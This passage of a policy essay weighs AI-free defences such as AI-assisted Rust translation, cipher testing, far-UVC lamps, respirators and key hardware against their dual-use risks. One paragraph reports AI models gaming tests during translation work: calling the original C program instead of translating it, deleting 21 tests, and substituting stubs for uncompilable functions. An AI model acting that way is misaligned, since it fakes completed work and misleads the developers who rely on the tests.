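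A small set of tests can fail to distinguish a fairly good translation from a very poor one. Wang and colleagues translated a JavaScript interpreter called mujs with and without their stage-by-stage method. Both versions passed all 187 visible tests, but on a standard JavaScript test suite of 9,853 cases, the stage-by-stage version passed 84% and the other passed 36%.

Differential fuzzing tests more cases. It runs each input through both programs and reports any difference in output. Google used it to check an AI translation of giflib, a library that reads GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran about as fast as the original, but that the work still needed human oversight. Runtime Verification, a company that sells software proofs, did the same with a piece of the Linux kernel that once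 had a serious flaw. The flaw was a mismatch between a step that counted items to reserve memory and a later step that wrote them, so the engineers kept both steps in the version they tested. Fuzzing can still miss differences that appear only on very unusual inputs, such as the video frame split into 65,536 pieces that exposed the FFmpeg flaw.

AI can also write missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius used Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests cost a median of $4.20 per library and exercised a median of 91% of the branches, the points where a program chooses between paths. These tests were as useful for guiding translation as tests written by experts. But the largest library had about 3,500 lines, and a test that runs a branch once can miss a bug that appears only with other inputs.

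Models sometimes cheat when their instructions reward passing tests. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the model called the original C program instead of translating it. In another, an agent checking the work removed 21 tests. Sumner had to stop Claude from substituting stubs for functions that would not compile. Developers should therefore run the final tests somewhere the translating model cannot change them.

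### Where unsafe code remains

Newer methods leave far less unsafe code than c2rust does. For `tail`, a small utility that prints the end of a file, Wang and colleagues' system turned 1,758 lines of C into 2,511 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks. An earlier method that used AI to clean up c2rust's output produced 11,663 lines with 297 declarations of raw pointers, which bypass Rust's checks.

Libraries are harder to make completely safe, because C programs may still call them. Arvinte and Cornelius's tool puts a thin unsafe wrapper around the safe code so that those programs keep working. Removing the wrapper eliminates the last unsafe code but breaks every C program that uses the library.

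In Bun, about 27,000 of 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, close to Android's share. Most of the blocks are a single line, often a call to a C or C++ library. Bun still relies on several large C or C++ libraries, including the engine that runs JavaScript, and the translation did not make them memory-safe.

### How long 100 million lines would take

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year to translate it by hand, or about 178,000 lines per engineer per year. IFP's target of 100 million lines equals about 187 programs of Bun's size. The table shows how long one team would take to translate them one after another.

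| Method | One program | 187 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Three engineers by hand | 1 year | 187 years |
| One engineer with AI, until the new code replaced the old | 11 days | 5.6 years |
| With AI, until a stable public release | 109 days | 56 years |

Twenty teams working at once would need about nine years by hand, or between three months and three years with AI. The 109 days run from the start of the translation to the stable release on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). That release also contained many new features, so the translation alone would have taken less time. The year by hand may not include all the testing before a release.

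Estimates of what it costs for people to rewrite code vary enormously. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, Sumner's estimate implies about $1.40 a line, while the industry estimate that Wallach cites is $1,000 a line. Much of the gap is probably because translating a familiar program into a similar language is much easier than replacing unfamiliar code and getting every user to accept the new version. AI speeds up writing the code more than it speeds up getting users to accept it.

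Bun's rewrite cost about 31 cents a line in AI use alone. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, which is within IFP's budget. The 11-day pace equals almost 1.5 million lines a month, faster than Hunt's target. But Van Deursen's warning still applies to most old software. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three requirements for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and money to spend on AI without knowing how well it will work. Bun's tests make over a million checks. The libraries IFP most wants to translate are neglected C libraries with one volunteer maintainer each, which are unlikely to have anything similar.

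### Testing ciphers and proving code correct

AI can also help build cryptography that runs without AI, by testing schemes before they are adopted, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK. If HAWK had survived the testing, its users could have signed messages without the model.

But a cipher that survives an attack by this year's model provides limited assurance that it will survive next year's. Cryptographers would have to repeat the test with better models for as long as the cipher stayed in use, perhaps for decades. This continuing dependence on AI is mild, because the cipher works between tests and a few research groups can test it for everyone.

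A machine-checked proof is more durable. It shows that cryptographic code meets its specification for every possible input, and a small program checks each step. Firefox has included cryptographic code with such proofs since 2017, years before language models could have helped much. The proofs take a lot of skilled work, but AI can now write many of them. The model's mistakes do little harm because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

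The specification still needs careful human review. A proof would have caught the missing hash-length check in wolfSSL only if the specification had required a minimum length. A proof that the arithmetic was correct would not have revealed the timing leak behind EUCLEAK.

### An assistant for sealing a building

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who funds biosecurity projects, has suggested an AI assistant that would guide people through making their buildings resistant to pathogens. It might help a family choose a room, seal the gaps and work out how large a filter to buy. The finished room would then protect them without AI.

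However, people would want this help during the emergency, when power or internet access might be failing. A government could avoid most of this dependence by using AI in advance to draft guides for common types of building, having engineers check them, and distributing them on paper. A live assistant could still help with unusual buildings. Advice that left people with too little fresh air would be dangerous, so each guide should explain how to check carbon dioxide with a cheap meter.

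### Building once and defending every day

AI's mistakes have different consequences in translating a library into a memory-safe language than in detecting intrusions. If a model gets one translation in ten wrong, developers can spend months finding and repairing the failures before release, or try again with a better model. If a detector misses one intrusion in ten, attackers can keep trying, and after 20 independent attempts the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The library's memory safety, by contrast, doesn't decline when attackers get better models.

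This advantage depends on developers catching the translator's mistakes, and they will not catch all of them. Several of Bun's 19 known regressions, all now fixed, came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one, an assertion in the original code both checked a result and added a file to a list. Rust leaves the equivalent line out of release builds, so the released program never added the file.

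Mistakes like this can also create security flaws that have nothing to do with memory. A project reported on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026) used AI to search Rust code and confirmed 63 flaws by triggering each one, including two in Chromium's image-processing code. A translation is new code, so years of use have not yet exposed the mistakes in its logic. That justifies leaving obscure, isolated components for later, but it is a weak reason to keep C in components that handle data from strangers. In one part of Bun, the translation carried over an old mistake that could have made the program write past the end of a list, but Rust stopped the program instead.

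Maintainers may also end up with code they don't understand. Sumner tried to prevent this by keeping the Rust close to the original Zig, so that anyone who knew the old program could follow the new one. But the team has since changed how it works. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 changes by Bun's automated account in a month and 790 by Sumner. He also quotes Sumner's remark that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Bun may therefore be coming to depend on AI to maintain its code as well as to write it. A funder could guard against this by paying people to learn each translated library well enough to repair it without AI.

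Large migrations may also be feasible only with frontier models. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and calls the project "the bleeding edge of what's possible". The smaller translations worked with ordinary commercial models, so this requirement will probably ease, but for now a programme on IFP's scale would depend heavily on a few companies. Gergely reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time in the summer of 2026. By then the Rust version of Bun was already running inside Anthropic's coding tool, and it did not need Fable to run.

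The finished software does not depend on AI capability, except for the repairs it will need, but a plan to translate 100 million lines does. IFP openly bets that models will keep improving. If models became unavailable halfway through, everyone could still use the libraries already translated, but people would have to rewrite the rest by hand.

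## Does leaving AI out remove the dual-use problem?

A defence can pass the removal test and still be useful to attackers. Cryptography contains no AI, yet the gangs that lock hospitals' files for ransom could not operate without it. Whether an AI-free defence avoids the dual-use problem depends on the technology and how it might help attackers.

### The case for yes

The claim that leaving AI out removes the dual-use problem is easiest to defend for lamps that disinfect indoor air. The summary of a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, lists indoor air disinfection among measures that protect people from pandemics "without generating any apparent new threats of their own". Making these lamps doesn't require training a model, and stealing one wouldn't give anyone a weapon. Much the same is true of masks.

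The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI-based defences are harder to limit to defensive use. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that most AI inherently favours neither attack nor defence, and that the outcome depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. This makes AI different from equipment such as a respirator, which cannot be retrained.

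Lamps and masks also create almost no demand for AI. If a government spends $500 million on elastomeric respirators, the money buys silicone and filters and doesn't help AI companies fund their next model.

Leaving AI out is a good answer to the worry that a defence will make AI more capable. But a defence can help attackers in four ways that have nothing to do with AI. Attackers may use it themselves, or learn something harmful from the research behind it. It may shield an aggressor from retaliation or from the aggressor's own weapon. And people who feel protected may take more risks.

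### Defences that advance AI anyway

Some AI-free defences still fund AI companies or add to what models can do. Translating 100 million lines of C at Bun's price per line would send about $31 million to AI companies. This would probably have little effect on AI capability, since the same companies already sell coding help to everyone else. Testing ciphers is more of a problem, because cryptographers who want models to test new schemes need models that are good at breaking them. A company that trains a model to do this has also built a tool for attackers.

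The biggest exception is hardware that guards model weights, because it also protects the developer's lead over rivals. A company that expects a rival to copy its model within months has less reason to spend billions on training one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that adversaries may keep pace with a US government project to build superintelligence if espionage is possible. Better security makes a lead last longer, which makes racing for one more attractive.

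Stealing model weights also speeds up AI, so none of this is a reason to leave weights unprotected. But a funder who chose AI-free defence to avoid speeding up AI should not group weight security with lamps.

### Criminals and police states encrypt too

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. It encrypted files with AES and protected the AES keys with RSA, so only the attackers could unlock the files. Encryption protects patients' records because nobody can read them without the key, and the attackers relied on the same property.

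Criminals also use encryption to talk privately. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 people, many of them in organised crime. French and Dutch police got into the network in 2020, and by 2023 the messages had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Governments use the same mathematics to keep their secrets. China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, requires encryption for state secrets, which can include the files of security services that jail dissidents.

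Restricting encryption would mostly affect people who obey the restrictions, because ransomware authors can copy any published cipher from a free library. Police did not have to break EncroChat's cipher, because they installed software on its phones to read messages before they were encrypted. A deliberately weakened cipher would also have exposed everyone who banks or shops online.

Repressive governments are a harder case, because they use encryption against people with far fewer resources. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, suggests that "whose interest is this in?" is often a clearer question than whether a technology is defensive. Both governments and dissidents use freely available encryption, but it does more for dissidents, who usually have only a phone. Without it, a security service could still send couriers, build a private network or hire mathematicians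 to write its own cipher.

New spending on cryptography changes even less for criminals. A ransomware gang needs its victims' files to stay unreadable for a few weeks, and existing ciphers already ensure that. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 turned out to make RSA easy to break, some victims might be able to recover their files until the gangs also switched to ML-KEM.

Attackers have adopted memory-safe languages as well. The BlackCat ransomware, which appeared in 2021, was written in Rust, and Microsoft reported in 2022 that the Hive gang had moved its software from Go to Rust. Go is already memory-safe, so memory safety can't have been the main reason for Hive's switch. Microsoft noted that Rust programs are also harder for investigators to reverse-engineer.

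Safer code could make it harder for police to break into criminals' servers. When a British-led operation took over the LockBit gang's website in February 2024, the gang's leader blamed a buffer overflow in PHP, a web language whose interpreter is written in C. If servers ran memory-safe code, police would lose some openings of this kind, but so would the gangs, which attack far more servers than the police do.

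A hardware wallet protects a thief's cryptocurrency as well as a rightful owner's, and the police cannot seize the funds without the key. This is a drawback, though criminals can already buy these wallets in electronics shops.

Germicidal lamps and masks give attackers very little they don't already have. Laboratories have used conventional germicidal lamps for decades. Someone preparing a pathogen needs only a few good respirators, which are cheap and openly sold, so a stockpile of 30 million gives a terrorist cell almost no extra help, though it greatly helps the public.

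### Masks and ciphers on export-control lists

Governments have long treated some of these defences as dual-use goods. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, 42 states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. The list of controlled goods includes cryptographic equipment and certain protective masks.

Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* explains that cryptography is subject to export controls because it "could be used to undermine or threaten international and national security". The EU (2025) list that puts Wassenaar's controls into European law covers equipment that keeps data confidential using a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, which includes every version of AES. It also covers RSA above 512 bits and lattice-based post-quantum schemes, and names Kyber, which became ML-KEM.

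The exemptions are wide, covering digital signatures, authentication, banking, and most products that anyone can buy in a shop and install without much help. A hardware security module that only signs software updates should therefore be exempt, while one that encrypts a company's general data may need a licence. Equipment for breaking cryptography has its own entry.

The mask entry, 1A004, covers full-face masks and filter canisters designed or modified for defence against biological agents, radioactive materials or chemical weapons. It includes powered respirators designed for that purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) modelled its own entry on Wassenaar's.

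The EU list's control on full-face masks does not cover N95s or elastomeric half-masks, and the list exempts equipment limited to hazards specific to medicine, farming and other civil industries. But it still controls equipment proven to work against biological agents, which it defines as pathogens or toxins selected or modified to do more harm, even when civilians use that equipment. A manufacturer might therefore need permission to export powered respirators or filter cartridges designed specifically against engineered pathogens, but would not need it for cartridges meant for ordinary hospital use.

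An entry on the list shows that governments see military value in a product, but not that attackers gain more from it than defenders do. Neither germicidal lamps nor memory-safe compilers appear to be on the list.

### Research that finds the weak points

Biodefence research can be dangerous because researchers may have to obtain or create the pathogen they want to defend against. Malet (2010), in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, points out that nobody can make a smallpox or anthrax vaccine without first obtaining the virus or the spores. Finding out how an enemy might make a microbe drug-resistant can mean making a drug-resistant microbe.

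Outsiders can have trouble telling defensive work from offensive work. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) describes US projects that newspapers revealed in September 2001. Government agencies had built a small plant that could produce biological agents, had tested bomblets of a Soviet design, and had a project involving a genetically engineered strain of anthrax. The agencies called the work defensive and legal, but the combination of capabilities and secrecy raised doubts at home and abroad.

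Testing lamps and masks requires much less work with dangerous pathogens. Laboratories test N95 filters with salt particles rather than pathogens, and the far-UVC experiments described earlier used a common bacterium and a mouse virus.

Any thorough test of a defence records the conditions in which it performs worst. Research on how microbes survive in air could also help someone who wants them to survive longer. The US munitions rules on biological agents, *Category XIV*, treat some microbes as weapons if genetic changes help them persist outdoors or get past protective equipment. The officials who wrote those rules evidently expected attackers to study defences. For lamps and masks, the sensible precaution is to publish average performance and safety data freely and to review experiments that test ways to defeat the protection.

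*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reviews work by Shapiro and Siegel on whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. According to their work, this depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

By that standard, a bug in a Rust library is fairly safe to publish once a fix exists, because developers can rebuild their programs within days. The scanners that find such bugs help attackers as much as maintainers, but there is less unsafe code to search in Rust than in C. A flaw in a security chip is harder to handle, because owners may have to replace the hardware. When Roche published EUCLEAK, many of the affected YubiKeys could not receive new firmware.

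Cryptography is the extreme case because testing a cipher means trying to break it, and any test that breaks it is an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind the weaknesses they confirmed in December 2026 because system owners need months or years to change algorithms. If the work had stopped at building ciphers, nobody would have this dangerous knowledge yet, but owners would also not know to replace the weak algorithms.

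### Shields that frighten the neighbours

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that when a state makes itself safer, it often makes other states less safe, even if it has no wish to threaten them. He contrasts this problem, called the security dilemma, with protecting a house, where bars on the windows alarm nobody except burglars.

Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on building railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built a railway, while Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage" if it alone built one. If both built them, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memo's author considered a railway defensive if Britain owned it and offensive if Russia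 did, and, as Jervis notes, left out the possibility that neither would build.

Missile defence is the best-known modern case of a defence that can encourage attack. Nuclear-armed states deter one another because each could strike back after an attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. A leading military power that expected others to acquire such a defence might even attack before it lost its advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union took these risks seriously enough to sign a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. In the 1980s, the US Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an impenetrable shield proved infeasible.

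Like a missile shield, a respirator can help an aggressor, because it can protect the aggressor from its own weapon. At Loos in September 1915, the wind blew some of the British army's chlorine back over its own trenches. Koblentz lists the risk of infecting friendly forces among the main drawbacks of biological weapons, a risk that masks and lamps reduce.

Masks also favour the attacker, who knows when the release will happen and can tell their own side to put masks on an hour before. Koblentz points out that masks would stop a surprise attack only if it were detected in real time, which was not possible when he wrote. People could wear masks throughout a crisis, but they would have to take them off to eat and drink. Lamps and building filters run all the time, so they protect against surprise attacks as well as expected ones.

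### Two countries, with and without masks

Suppose country A is considering attacking country B with a contagious pathogen. Without protection, the attack would do 100 units of harm in B, then spread back and do 80 in A. Masks and lamps cut the harm to a country that uses them by 90%. A's leaders would accept one unit of harm at home for every two they inflict on B, so the value of the attack to them is half the harm to B, minus the harm to A.

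| Who has protection | Harm to B | Harm to A | Value of the attack to A's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 80 | 50 − 80 = −30 |
| Only A | 100 | 8 | 50 − 8 = +42 |
| Only B | 10 | 80 | 5 − 80 = −75 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

When neither country is protected, A does not attack because it fears infecting its own people. If only A has masks and lamps, an attack becomes attractive, even though A has bought only defensive equipment. Once both countries are protected, A again has no reason to attack, and if it attacked anyway, the total harm would be 18 units instead of 180.

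The result for shared protection is less robust than the table suggests. If the pathogen can reach A only through the outbreak in B, then B's masks also protect A. B suffers 10 units of harm, and A suffers a tenth of the 8 units that would otherwise spread back. The attack is then worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 to A's leaders. That is a tenth of what they would gain with one-sided protection, but it is still positive, so something else has to deter them.

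The threat of retaliation would usually be enough to deter A. Masks and lamps don't protect against bombs or sanctions, so B can still retaliate by those means. In the example, expecting just 5 units of retaliation would put A's leaders off if both sides have protection, but it would take more than 42 if only A has it. The main difference from missile defence is that a working missile shield removes the victim's most powerful means of retaliation.

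Universal deployment is therefore a strong answer to the security dilemma, at least once it is complete. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technology widely when it favours defence. But if A is already protected and B will be within a year, A has a reason to attack before then, because an attack worth 42 today will be worth −3 or 4.2 once B is protected. A government that builds a large stockpile should shorten this period by helping its rivals build theirs or by sharing its surplus. Export controls that slow the sale of good masks would lengthen it.

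Sharing defences with a rival may reassure it more than inspections would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and concludes that rivals would have to be confident that the weapon really has this limit. They might also worry about the owner's other weapons. Rivals can easily be confident that a mask can't be used to attack them, but a warehouse full of masks doesn't show whether the owner also has a pathogen. Koblentz explains that inspectors would struggle to find out, because offensive and defensive biology use almost the same equipment.

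Not every defence can shield an aggressor this way. A country cannot install lamps throughout its cities overnight or in secret, so its rivals would have time to respond. A state with very secure computers could hack others with less fear of being hacked back, but its rivals can also use the Rust compiler, which is free. Encryption has hidden preparations for war for centuries, and new ciphers change that only slightly.

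Model weights could produce the most serious version of the dilemma. If one state had far more capable AI than anyone else and could keep the weights to itself, its rivals would see the security around those weights as part of the threat. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states might then find it rational to strike pre-emptively to defend their own security, and that concentrating a project in one secure place would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. Sharing works as a remedy for masks but is not an option here, because weight security is meant to stop the weights from spreading.

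### Feeling safe and taking more risks

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because one feels protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, cancelling the benefit and endangering pedestrians. Later work has mostly found smaller effects. A 2003 study of US seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless.

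The evidence on masks is mixed. Youpei Yan and colleagues used phone location data from the COVID-19 pandemic and reported in 2021 that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state ordered them to wear masks. They also went more often to restaurants and some other places. But states issued these orders while much else was changing, so other causes may explain part of the difference.

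A randomised trial in Bangladesh found the opposite. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2022), Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied 600 villages with about 342,000 adults and promoted masks in some of the villages. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and the share of people keeping their distance rose from 24% to 29%. The promotion may have reminded people of the danger, which a stockpile in a warehouse would not do. But the trial is better evidence than the phone data, because the villages that received the promotion were chosen at random.

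Even the American figures would not cancel a good mask's benefit. If a protection cuts the risk per hour by a fraction *r*, people have to increase their exposure by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*)

before they are back where they started. For a 40% cut this is 1.67, and for a 90% cut it is 10. Someone who was out for four hours a day and stayed out 24 minutes longer would increase their exposure by 10%, which would cancel only a protection weaker than about 9%. The calculation assumes that an extra minute is no riskier than the others. Restaurants break that assumption, because people take their masks off to eat.

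Building managers who install lamps might cut ventilation to save energy, which would worsen the air even while the lamps protected occupants from infection. Suppose a lamp provides 35 eACH, and the manager reduces ventilation from three air changes an hour to one. Airborne microbes rise by only about 6%, since total removal falls from 38 to 36. But the carbon dioxide that people add to the room triples, and ozone from the lamp rises from about 4 to 7 parts per billion under the assumptions used earlier.

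Programmers sometimes respond to a defence by deliberately taking more risk. Chromium's developers follow a rule that code may have at most two of three properties: handling data from strangers, using an unsafe language and running with high privileges. Rewriting a component in Rust, a safe language, allows it to handle strangers' data with high privileges. This is usually a reasonable trade and makes browsers faster, but a logic flaw in that component would do more damage. Strong encryption has probably also encouraged people to put more of their lives online, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Any added risk would have to be weighed against the benefits of online banking and medicine.

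Drivers and mask-wearers bear much of the risk they take, so they have a reason to limit it. An AI company that released a riskier model because the public had masks would bear very little of the added risk. A company that trusted its vault might also train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to have. There is no good evidence on how large these effects are, and we can infer little about them from studies of seat belts and masks. Governments should not accept a mask stockpile as part of a developer's case that its model is safe to release, at least until the people who need the masks have them.

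Protection can also discourage attackers. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* suggests that someone planning a biological attack might give up if lamps and filters seemed likely to stop it. A commenter there adds that the benefit depends on what the attacker does instead. Someone who switched to chemical weapons would probably kill fewer people, because chemicals do not spread from person to person.

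### How the five defences compare

Leaving AI out removes most of one dual-use problem but leaves the others in place. For lamps and masks, the remaining problem is small as long as other countries can have them too, because they give a few attackers little that they could not already buy and greatly benefit millions of potential victims. Memory-safe languages are nearly as good in this respect. Cryptography is dual-use in every sense, but its benefits are so widespread that this is a weak argument against it. The hardest case is a secure module for model weights, because its owner may gain as much from it as the public.

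| Defence | Makes AI more capable? | Do attackers use it? | Does the research help them? | Can it shield an aggressor? | Does it encourage risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC lamps | No | Hardly | A little | If one-sided, but slowly and visibly | Some, mainly through less ventilation |
| Respirators | No | A little | A little | Yes, if one-sided | Little, on the best evidence |
| Memory-safe languages | A little, through AI translation | Yes, in ransomware | A little | Hardly, since rivals can use them too | Some, when code gets more privileges |
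| Cryptography | Some, if companies train models to break ciphers | Yes, widely | Yes, a successful test is an attack | Some, by hiding preparations | Probably, but unmeasured |
| Hardware security modules | Not for signing keys, but probably for model weights | Some, to guard stolen money | Some, because chips are hard to fix | Yes, if one state alone has powerful AI | Possibly, through riskier AI training |

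## Threats these defences do not stop

Lamps, masks, compilers and keys each block particular routes of attack, so how much they reduce the total danger depends on which other routes stay open and how easily attackers can switch to them. Some of the harms people fear from AI don't involve breaking through a barrier.

### When a defender closes one route

Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to reach a target, with chances of success *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The attack fails only if all three fail, so the overall chance of success is

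1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

If an attacker tries three independent routes with success chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a defender completely closes the first route, which is the most likely to work, the attacker's chance of success falls only to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The improvement may be smaller than that, because the attacker can use the spare effort on the remaining routes. Suppose the attacker had time for one attempt on each of the three routes. Moving the first attempt to the second route gives a chance of success of 1 − 0.7² × 0.8 = 0.61, and making all three attempts there gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. These figures assume that a repeated attempt is as likely to work as the first, but if the second route failed because the target had no weakness there, trying again achieves nothing. An attacker who could concentrate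 from the beginning would have made all three attempts on the first route, with a chance of 0.88, so closing that route still lowers the chance to 0.66.

Closing a route of attack helps more when fewer others are open. In the example, closing the first route reduces the attacker's probability of success by 0.28 if the other two are open, but by 0.5 if they are already closed. A company with good login security therefore gains more from using Rust than one whose staff are easily tricked into giving out their passwords over the phone.

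Many attacks need several steps in sequence, such as getting in, gaining an administrator's rights and reaching the data. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about half the time, and blocking any one step stops it. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that many exploited flaws involve more than one type of weakness, so removing one type can stop attacks that also use others.

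Attackers have switched routes many times. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026) describes how they moved to Office macros and script files after browsers dropped insecure plug-ins such as Java and Flash. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in cases handled by Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025 as automatic filters improved, while telephone phishing rose to 11%. The timing is consistent with another switch, although these shares can't show that the same gangs changed methods.

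Switching takes resources, though, and sometimes a kind of crime largely ends. Gangs used to steal card numbers from the memory of shop tills just before the tills encrypted them. Elze credits two defences that do not use AI, chip cards and encryption from the card reader onwards, with making this unprofitable.

### Infection by other routes

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity funder, estimates that attacks on human bodies account for over 95% of existential biological risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Snyder-Beattie attributes under 5% to attacks on agriculture and under 1% to attacks on the planet's habitability. Among attacks on human bodies, Snyder-Beattie worries mostly about airborne pathogens because breathing is the hardest route into the body to close, which is also the argument for respirators.

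Masks and lamps don't protect against cholera in drinking water or malaria carried by mosquitoes. Chlorine, sewers and bed nets do, also without AI, and they work well where people have them. But malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa.

An attacker can also use food. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Nobody died. Salmonella rarely passes from person to person where sanitation is good, so the outbreak did not keep growing. An attack like that can hurt a lot of people but is unlikely to threaten a country.

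Diseases that are not airborne can also be catastrophic. HIV spreads through sex, blood and birth, and condoms and clean needles block it, yet it has killed more than 40 million people. The virus had reached several continents before doctors first described AIDS in 1981, so for years nobody knew to take precautions against it.

### Pandemics that nobody notices

*Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics* describes two ways a pandemic could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a highly lethal and contagious airborne disease appears in several travel hubs at once, and essential workers die or stay at home. Good respirators are the main remedy. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus with a long incubation period spreads quickly with few symptoms and does its serious harm years later, when it may already have infected most of humanity.

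Respirators can't help in the second case until somebody raises the alarm. The proposed way to detect the threat is metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, without choosing in advance what to look for. A program then compares samples from week to week and flags any sequence that is becoming steadily more common. That comparison doesn't require AI, though working out what an unfamiliar sequence does might.

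Lamps and ventilation would already be running, so they could slow an airborne virus from the first day. Suppose each infected person infects three others about ten days later. Infections then double every 6.3 days. If lamps cut transmission by 40%, each infected person infects 1.8 others, and the doubling time rises to 11.8 days.

With lamps, the virus still spreads, but fewer people are infected during each delay. If sequencing can detect the virus once one person in 1,000 has it, and collecting and confirming the samples takes two weeks, infections grow 4.7-fold in that time without lamps and 2.3-fold with them. The alarm therefore comes when 0.47% of people have the virus without lamps, or 0.23% with them. Lamps would make no difference for a virus that spreads like HIV.

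Detection is also not enough, because officials would still have to persuade people to take precautions against a disease that had not yet made anyone seriously ill. The proposal therefore includes trusted experts who can assess the threat, and research into cures for people already infected, whom masks cannot help.

### Attacks on crops

Snyder-Beattie gives several reasons for the low figure for agriculture. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, farmers grow many different crops, and scientists can engineer new varieties. Even if every crop vanished overnight, industry could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive.

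The last reason depends heavily on the word "existential". Hundreds of millions of survivors would prevent extinction, but billions of other people would starve, so Snyder-Beattie gives agriculture somewhat more weight among disasters that fall short of extinction. The habitability figure also leaves out starvation. If all photosynthesis stopped, the oxygen would last more than 1,000 years, but people would run out of ordinary food long before then.

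The American maize epidemic of 1970 supports both sides of the argument about crop diversity. A fungus destroyed about 15% of the crop because most of the country's hybrids shared a genetic trait that made them vulnerable to it. Seed companies had enough other varieties to replace most of the vulnerable ones within two years. A country with several such outbreaks at once, or without a seed industry, would recover more slowly.

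In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might infect many plants and animals as well as people. Respirators could protect people from these bacteria but would not protect crops.

These percentages can't be checked against a record of existential catastrophes, so they are one well-informed funder's judgement. They are a good reason to put airborne disease first, but a weaker reason to neglect crops, particularly for a government that cares about famines as well as extinction.

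### How computer breaches begin

There is far more evidence about attacks on computers. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant publishes figures for its own investigations, and SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate breakdown for attacks on cloud services. The table shows how intruders first got in.

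| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing by email | 16%, including text messages | 6% | 15% |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | Not listed | 16% |
| Compromised supplier | Counted separately | Not listed | 17% |
| Insider | Counted separately | Not listed | 14% |

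The two companies agree that about a third of breaches start with software flaws. They disagree about phishing, probably because they define it differently and their data cover different victims. In cloud services, where customers mostly rely on accounts and permissions, attackers rarely get in through software flaws.

Memory-safe languages can stop only some of the attacks in the first row. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog* (2026), by the network security company Aviatrix, classifies 31% of those with a known type as memory-safety flaws, 22% as injection and 13% as failures of authentication or access control. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) covers a shorter period and 182 catalogued flaws. Its ten leading types include 34 injection flaws and 32 memory-safety flaws, so memory safety accounts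 for at least 18% of the total.

If 31% of breaches start with a flaw, and between 18% and 31% of those flaws are memory errors, then memory-safe code would block the first step in roughly 5 to 10% of breaches. This estimate is crude because the catalogue counts flaws, and a single flaw in popular business software can lead to hundreds of breaches while another leads to one. Memory errors also matter much more in some settings, such as spyware for phones, and attackers use them in later steps as well as the first.

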